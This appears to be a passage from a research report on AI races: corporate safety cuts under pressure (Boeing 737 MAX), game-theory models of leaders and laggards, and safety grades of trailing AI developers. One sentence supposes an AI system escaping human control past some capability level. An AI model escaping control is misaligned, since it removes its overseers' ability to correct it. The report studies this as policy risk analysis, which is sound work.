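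Cohn and Wardlaw also summarise earlier research, most of which links higher debt to worse safety. Nie and Zhao found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, which have the strongest motive to gamble for resurrection. But Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that this study was small and didn't compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule.

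### Why safety is easy to cut

A company that delays a repair or shortens a training course saves money immediately. The benefits of safety work come over several years, through fewer stoppages, fewer lawsuits and lower wages for dangerous jobs. Serious accidents are rare, so a safety manager can seldom prove what last year's spending prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies generally don't track how much they spend on safety, partly because much of the cost is lost working time, such as the hours a faulty machine stands idle.

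A safety cut that loses money on average can still look successful at first. For example, a firm might save $1 million a year by dropping some inspections, but raise the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 1% to 3%. Its expected yearly loss from accidents grows by $2 million, twice the saving. But there is a 97% chance that the first year will pass without an accident, and the manager can then report $1 million in savings.

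Outsiders can't learn much from the firm's record either, because it would probably go ten years without an accident whether it kept the inspections (a 90% chance) or dropped them (74%). And if the firm would go bankrupt after paying $20 million, the extra risk costs its owners only $400,000 a year, so cutting the inspections is profitable for them.

A company can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should, because head office sets a budget and each plant finds savings where they will be least visible that year. Safety staff told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets were an important obstacle to their work. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. However, the statistical studies count injuries and don't measure spending, so they can't show whether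 companies cut safety spending before other spending.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that Boeing probably wouldn't put new engines on its 737 and would do better to design a new small aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. In August, Boeing announced a 737 with new engines, which it later called the 737 MAX. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

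Boeing thus responded to falling behind by copying its rival, a more cautious investment than designing a new aircraft. The danger came from how it adapted the old design. The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

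The fullest account of the pressure on Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on internal documents and interviews. They found that:

- Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to save money.
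- In 2013, managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had set out to avoid.
- Also in 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, so that it would attract less scrutiny from regulators and require less training.
- Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

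This is strong evidence that cost and schedule influenced decisions about safety. It is much weaker evidence that falling behind Airbus was the reason.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Boeing changed its plans after Airbus launched the A320neo | Boeing's own statements in January and August 2011 |
| A telephone call from the head of American Airlines prompted the change | Reporting by the *New York Times* |
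| Cost and schedule affected safety decisions | Internal documents and interviews with managers |
| Boeing would have made safer decisions if it had been ahead | Inference, with no direct evidence |

Boeing's other projects make that inference doubtful. In January 2013, regulators grounded its 787 after battery fires, and investigators later found flawed safety assumptions and poor oversight much like those behind the MAX. The 787 had first flown in 2009, a year before Airbus launched the A320neo. Pressure on the MAX also continued after it had become a success, with more than 3,600 orders by March 2017. In June 2018, a senior supervisor at the factory warned that the production schedule was endangering safety, but Boeing kept increasing production.

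Lack of money doesn't explain the cuts either. According to the economist William Lazonick, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019 and paid another $17.4 billion in dividends.

### What protects safety

By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than twice the estimated $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Less dramatic accidents also cost companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in a company's value, and they estimated that each injury cost about $99,000. Bad management could explain some of this, since it can both cause injuries and reduce a company's value.

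These costs can come too late to affect anyone's decisions. After the MAX first flew in 2016, Boeing gave the plane's chief engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule. The first crash came more than two years later.

Before a dangerous airline has an accident, insurers can raise its premiums, staff can demand higher pay and passengers can choose another airline. *Consumer Responses to Corporate Bankruptcy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay 22% less for a flight when they knew that the airline was bankrupt, mostly because they worried about its quality. But unlike a bankruptcy, a postponed inspection usually isn't public knowledge. In a book chapter on airline competition, Savage writes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the most important part of what they sell. An airline therefore gains few customers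 by being safer than its rivals.

Regulators can inspect what customers can't see, and Rose's results for large airlines may reflect regulators' success. But regulators also depend on what companies tell them. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. A government audit cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA got its first complete picture of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. Even then, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules.

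### Short of money or short of time

The studies of debt and profit don't directly test whether falling behind makes companies less safe, because a company that is behind may have plenty of money. Rose's work comes closest. It adjusts for conditions in each year, so it partly compares an airline's profits with its rivals', but profit and debt are both poor guides to a company's rank.

Research on mining suggests that companies also neglect safety when an hour of production becomes more valuable. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied how safety at US metal mines changed with world metal prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose, its injury rate increased substantially and it broke more safety rules, even though it was earning more. At higher prices, each hour spent on safety meant giving up more valuable output. When a mine received extra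 cash without this incentive to produce more, its injury rate fell.

A race could encourage haste for the same reason a high metal price does, because more is lost with each week of delay. That would explain why Boeing cut testing while it had billions to spare, and why scientists who feared a rival did hastier work. But a close race hurries the leader as well as the competitors behind, just as a high price encourages haste at every mine that sells the metal.

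More competition doesn't always lead to more accidents. The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards, although better technology could have hidden a small increase.

To separate the effects of rank and money, researchers would need to compare companies with similar finances but different positions in the same race. Boeing was rich and behind in 2011, but we can't tell from one company's case what it would have done if it had been ahead.

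## Formal models of AI races

Researchers can use a formal model to work out what similar developers would do in different positions, which they can't do with a case study. In models of AI races, developers can usually move faster by accepting a higher chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The models differ on whether the leader or a trailing developer accepts more of this risk, and on whether a trailing developer's carelessness can do any harm while someone else is ahead.

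### The weakest team is the most reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to µ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

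A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range µ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 0.5, for example, dropping all precautions is worth more than any possible advantage in skill.

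If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With three teams, e = 1 and µ = 2.4, the safety level is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Position can't affect anyone's choice because nobody knows who is ahead.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses:

s = x / (en − e + 1)

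In the example this is x/3. On average, the weakest of the three teams has a capability of 0.6, the middle one 1.2 and the strongest 1.8, so their safety levels are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A weaker team cuts safety more because low safety hurts it only if it wins, which rarely happens. This matches the popular belief that trailing competitors take more risk, and the weakest team's project would have an 80% chance of ending in disaster. But the strongest team still has the highest score and always wins, so the trailing teams' recklessness does no damage and the actual risk is the winner's 40%.

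If every team knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from the leader. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to it and losing would be worth 0.4, so it would undercut the leader. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and losing would also be worth 0.3, so it would not gain by trying. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore 0.6, or 0.3 divided by 0.5.

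A close rival can thus make a leader careless without overtaking it. In the three-team example, the average lead is 0.6, which suggests a risk of 40%. The true figure is about 47%, because a leader is already completely safe with a lead of 1, and any lead beyond that doesn't reduce the risk further. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this case and four others.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
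|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 0% | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 52% | 60% | 62% |

In every row, the race is safest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. It is usually most dangerous when they know everyone's, but in the third row, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, that is safer than each developer knowing only its own.

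### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model for two states by letting the lower-scoring state win sometimes. How often depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting its precautions, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10.

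More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the safety gained when states are far apart outweighs the safety lost when they are close, unless the race is highly decisive, so races are usually safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore depends heavily on their assumption that luck plays no part.

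A competitor's beliefs about its position can matter more than its actual position. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The United States was ahead, but it hurried because it feared that it wasn't.

### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents the two-state race mentioned earlier as *International Races for Risky Technologies*. It was still a working paper in September 2026, when *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cited it. In this race, unlike in the previous two models, a state that is behind can cause the disaster itself.

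Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. At the third level, a state can deploy the technology safely and win. Before that, it can wait or deploy what it has. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster, while a state with second-level knowledge can deploy a basic version more safely. If the leader's attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard's attempt can still win or cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

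Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys its basic version, the race ends with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if p × e is greater than d, where e is enmity. Let d be 0.11. If enmity is 0.8 and p is 0.5, p × e is 0.4, so the laggard deploys. If enmity is only 0.2, p × e is 0.1, so the laggard waits. It also waits if enmity is 0.8 but its technology is so weak that p is only 0.12, because p × e is then 0.096.

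A trailing state therefore cuts corners only if it badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. In the full model, a trailing state that waits may catch up, but the same product of enmity and technical performance still determines whether it cuts corners.

If such a laggard catches up, the race can become safer. With second-level knowledge, it can deploy the basic version at a lower risk, 1% instead of 11% in one of Stafford and colleagues' examples. Until the laggard catches up, the leader may also deploy sooner than it would like, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is weaker, catching up has the opposite effect, because a laggard that would have waited while behind starts to deploy once it is level.

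*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both countries race when they are nearly level and each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe, and both pause when catastrophe would be bad enough. In part of the range between these cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

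A simplified version shows why. Suppose the leader is certain to win unless it pauses while the laggard races, in which case the laggard has a 30% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Only the winner's technology can cause a catastrophe.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Races | Races |
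| 1.4 to 5.7 | Pauses | Races |
| Above 5.7 | Pauses | Pauses |

The leader pauses first because it already has a good chance of winning safely. The laggard has only its share of the world's safety to lose, so the threatened loss must be much larger before it pauses too. The middle row, where only the laggard races, is still less dangerous than an all-out race. The laggard's 15% risk matters only if it wins, which happens 30% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 4.5%, compared with 15% if both raced.

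The threat of catastrophe can restrain a country only if restraint makes catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy, because the same risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. Suppose the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whoever deploys it, and a rival is about to deploy it. Waiting would not reduce that risk, so a country will go first whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or a billion.

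### When only the frontier is dangerous

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's two 2026 models of races both assume that danger depends on the most advanced technology in existence, so a firm that is behind adds no danger. Fudenberg also helped develop the 1983 model in which a follower drops out of a patent race.

In the first model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms start at the same point and advance at the same speed. Each decides only when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

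If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology. Beyond that level, the extra profit from going further is too small to justify the risk even if the rival stays put, and both firms know that if one stops there, the other will too. The race also never stops before the point at which a monopolist would. If a rival's progress doesn't affect the percentage by which a firm can raise its profits, these two limits coincide, and competing firms stop where a monopolist would. The firms are level until one of them stops, so the model doesn't show how falling behind would affect them.

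Their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, does have a leader and a follower. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1, and it cuts safety by going too fast. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, and it grows as that firm moves further beyond.

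In the cautious equilibrium, called pacing, the follower always races at full speed, because catching up raises its profit and creates no danger. The leader may pause until the follower or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. The trailing firm behaves more aggressively than the leader, but only the leader's choice affects the risk.

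Whether firms can sustain this depends on how dangerous racing is. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's progress. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development.

| Danger of racing (effective hazard rate) | In the example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not |
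| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader with a small lead slows down if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races, because a temporary slowdown would cost it about 1.5% of its expected profits. A leader whose technology is already far beyond what safety research can handle races in either case, because a pause would take too long to make the technology safe.

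### Many developers, one prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

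When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race, even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 60% chance of causing one whoever builds it. A single firm would expect to lose 20 and wouldn't build it. But if ten others are racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, while one that joins with an equal chance of winning expects to lose about 56. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms that a catastrophe would harm anyway "may as well participate" and hope to win.

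These firms choose once, like Armstrong and colleagues' teams, so none of them falls behind partway through and reacts.

Gan distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. The first is the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The second is the shared hazard, since each of three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan then calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept the delay. In the table, "research share" is the proportion of a lab's computing power used to make AI more capable.

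| What drives the labs | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Research share | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule for all labs) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

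A common rule would cut risk by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone would cut it by 63. But if a rule first made each lab count all the danger it adds, removing the contest would then cut risk by only 27 points. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add make each other worse, so most of the risk can't be attributed to either one alone.

The figures in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose a 50% research share. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the contest's contribution, averaged across the two ways of measuring it, falls from 65% to 44% of the gap.

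In Gan's model, the labs are level, but the payoff formula can also be used to calculate how much a lab would gain from hurrying when it is behind. When three labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. If one lab is a year ahead of the other two, the gain is about 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each follower. The followers therefore have slightly more reason to hurry than the leader, but all three have less reason than if they were level.

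### Whose carelessness counts

Suppose a leader's technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a rival has a 20% chance of overtaking the leader. The rival then cuts safety, which raises its own technology's risk of disaster from 5% to 30%. How much this matters depends on an assumption unrelated to either side's psychology.

| Whose technology can cause the disaster | Total risk before the cut | Total risk after |
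|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's, at the frontier | 5% | 5% |
| Only the winner's | 5% | 10% |
| Either side's, whoever wins | 10% | 34% |

The models divide along the same lines.

| Model | Who takes more risk | Whose conduct can cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | The weaker teams | The winner's |
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | A leader with a close rival | The winner's |
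| Stafford and colleagues | A capable laggard with high enmity | Either side's |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The follower races, and the leader may pause | The frontier firm's |
| Gan | All labs equally, because they are level | Every lab's |

A trailing developer can be reckless in any of these models, but this is seriously dangerous only in models where the developer can cause a disaster without first taking the lead. The same is true of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which a player who lost could never suffer the setback.

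The assumption about whose precautions count also changes how much risk competitors take. Emery-Xu and colleagues count only the winner's precautions in their basic model. When they counted the loser's too, the race became more dangerous, and the danger grew with the loser's influence. Precautions then resemble a public good, which benefits everyone while its provider bears the burden.

Counting the loser's precautions as well as the winner's can raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 1.6. If only the winner's precautions count, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.4 and the risk is 60%, because a team that expects to hate the outcome if it loses gains nothing by making a rival's win safer.

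The right assumption probably depends on the danger. If an AI system might escape human control once it passes some unknown level of capability, the first developer to reach that level faces most of the risk. *Racing to Ruin* makes this assumption. But it treats a level as safe for everyone once the leader has passed it, even though a follower might reach the same level later with far weaker precautions.

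A developer that is behind can still harm outsiders through accidents or misuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby. The leak would have been just as deadly whether the Soviet programme was ahead or behind. For such dangers, I find it hard to defend the assumption that only the winner can cause harm, so models that rely on it probably understate the harm a careless developer can do when it is behind.

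### Remedies

Making defeat less harmful to the losers helps in nearly every model. Halving enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' three-team example cuts the risk from 40% to 14% when teams know their own capabilities, and from 47% to 27% when they know everyone's. Stafford and colleagues found that enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. When Gan makes the prize half as sensitive to arrival dates, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could make defeat less harmful by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging.

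Mergers also reduce the number of competitors, which usually lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

Limiting developers' resources has mixed effects. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra money on safety. They therefore see a case for having few, well-funded firms, and for a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

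Safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and neither state deploys its most powerful technology if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger reductions make the race safer. The problem is milder in Gan's model. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but labs offset part of the benefit by putting 75% into capability research, up from 50%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying within its limits.

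Other countries could try to reduce the danger from a frustrated laggard by helping it catch up, so that it can compete more safely, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both approaches and would rather reduce enmity or discourage both sides from deploying the technology. Their caution seems right, because outsiders would have to know how capable and hostile the laggard was. If they misjudged either, helping it catch up could make a harmless laggard dangerous.

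The models differ on whether one developer can make a race safer by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model of three labs, the rivals follow only partly. When one lab cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. A voluntary agreement to follow the rule wouldn't last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

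### What transparency does

Transparency can mean that developers know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found this dangerous when rivals turn out to be close, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found it mostly helpful when luck plays a large part. Neither result supports a blanket rule of secrecy or publication, because a developer that can prove it has a long lead may feel less pressure to rush, while two developers that discover they are level may both start to take less care over safety.

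Developers may also be able to see whether a rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, and disaster becomes certain. If they learn quickly, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like to stop second. The frontier then overshoots, but by less the faster firms detect a stop.

When a firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. With very little trust, both race until disaster, and with a lot of trust they almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust, Fudenberg and Koh found that detecting a rival's stop faster can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. If detection is slow, waiting to confirm that a rival has stopped exposes a firm to risk for a long time, so it may prefer to stop at once. Somewhat faster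 detection makes waiting less risky, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead that its rival can't undo. When the danger is moderate, firms can therefore sustain restraint only if the delay is short. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, inside companies to report on unreleased models. This wouldn't help if racing were so safe that firms preferred it anyway.

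The most radical form of transparency is to share the research itself. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added. They would then slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, publication would be delayed, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that published findings could also make a laggard that had been too weak to gamble capable enough to try.

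## What AI developers behind the frontier have done

Theoretical models of races give conflicting answers about whether leaders or trailing developers take more risk, so the companies' own records are important evidence. If being behind makes developers careless, trailing companies should publish fewer safety evaluations than leaders and release models sooner after testing them, and companies that fall behind should loosen their safety rules. Trailing companies do publish fewer evaluations. But there is hardly any evidence on how soon companies release models after testing, and the best-documented cases of loosened rules come from the leaders.

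### Who is ahead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead as of December 2026, and the order among them changes within weeks. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next. Google took first place the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both ahead of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

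Other rankings have the same leading group but not always the same model in first place. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that tracks ability over time, which Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December.

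Google's best model before Gemini 4 Argon was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon appeared at the end of September and was Google's first model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months. It returned Google to the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

A developer's position also depends on the test. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four weeks later, in October, the same models scored 50 and 57 respectively on a new version of the index.

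Most of the challengers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each release, Raschka measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

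The true gaps are probably larger, because the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A company that trails overall can still lead in part of the market. When Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall index, models from Moonshot, Meta and xAI beat it on a test of office-style knowledge work.

### Safety grades

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent independent comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The top possible score is 4.3.

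| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

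The three companies that now lead on ability have an average grade of 2.3 on the index, and the other six average under 0.8. If grades had nothing to do with ability, the chance of those three taking the top three places would be 1 in 84. They also lead on risk assessment, the part of the index most relevant to whether companies cut safety work, because it covers the tests they actually ran. All three received a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and the other four failed.

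However, the grades partly measure how much a company is willing to explain, so a secretive company that tested thoroughly would score badly. The five companies that answered the institute's survey had the five highest scores, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores mix testing with governance and transparency, and don't certify how safe any model is in use.

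Comparing the two editions avoids some of this problem, since a company's openness probably changes less than its grade. Among the five trailing companies graded both times, three grades fell, one rose and one stayed the same. Among the three leaders, one grade fell and two stayed the same. This weakly supports the prediction, but a single different grade in either group would change that impression.

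### Who publishes tests

Chinese developers, all of them behind the American leaders, have published very few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, nine of them by launch and the other 22 after people were already using the model.

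The count is weaker evidence against these companies than it looks, because it goes back to 2021 and so includes many models too weak to be dangerous, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish. SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese companies, so the figure doesn't show how much less they publish than American ones.

Several of these companies changed their behaviour in late 2026 while still behind. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first report from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

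Moonshot's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction, because the company was trying to catch up and still deliberately made its model worse at hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The precaution also suits open weights, because a user who downloads the model can't restore the missing knowledge just by switching off a filter.

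The sacrifice was limited, though. The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot still released a far better hacking tool than its predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro also remained the best open-weight model overall. Moonshot showed that a trailing company will give something up for safety, but not that it would accept falling further behind.

Mistral, the leading European developer, is at the other extreme. It has published no full safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that its leadership often downplays the risks of advanced AI. Mistral first appeared in the institute's index in 2026, so there is no earlier grade to show whether it has become more or less careful.

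Amazon is harder to judge because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. Its Ergo model matches the overall score that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June 2026. Within days of Fable 5's release that month, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the institute. Six months later, anyone could download a model with a similar score. An overall score doesn't show that Ergo is equally good at hacking or biology. But safeguards at a trailing developer still matter, because a model six months behind the frontier may have abilities that worried a government when they were new.

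### Time between testing and release

To check whether trailing companies rush, researchers would need to know when each company finished a model, how long it tested the model and what it changed as a result. Companies rarely publish this information. A late safety report is ambiguous, because the company may have tested late or been slow to write up the results.

The few known dates don't suggest that trailing companies always hurry. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Until then it could still have withdrawn the model, which a company can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

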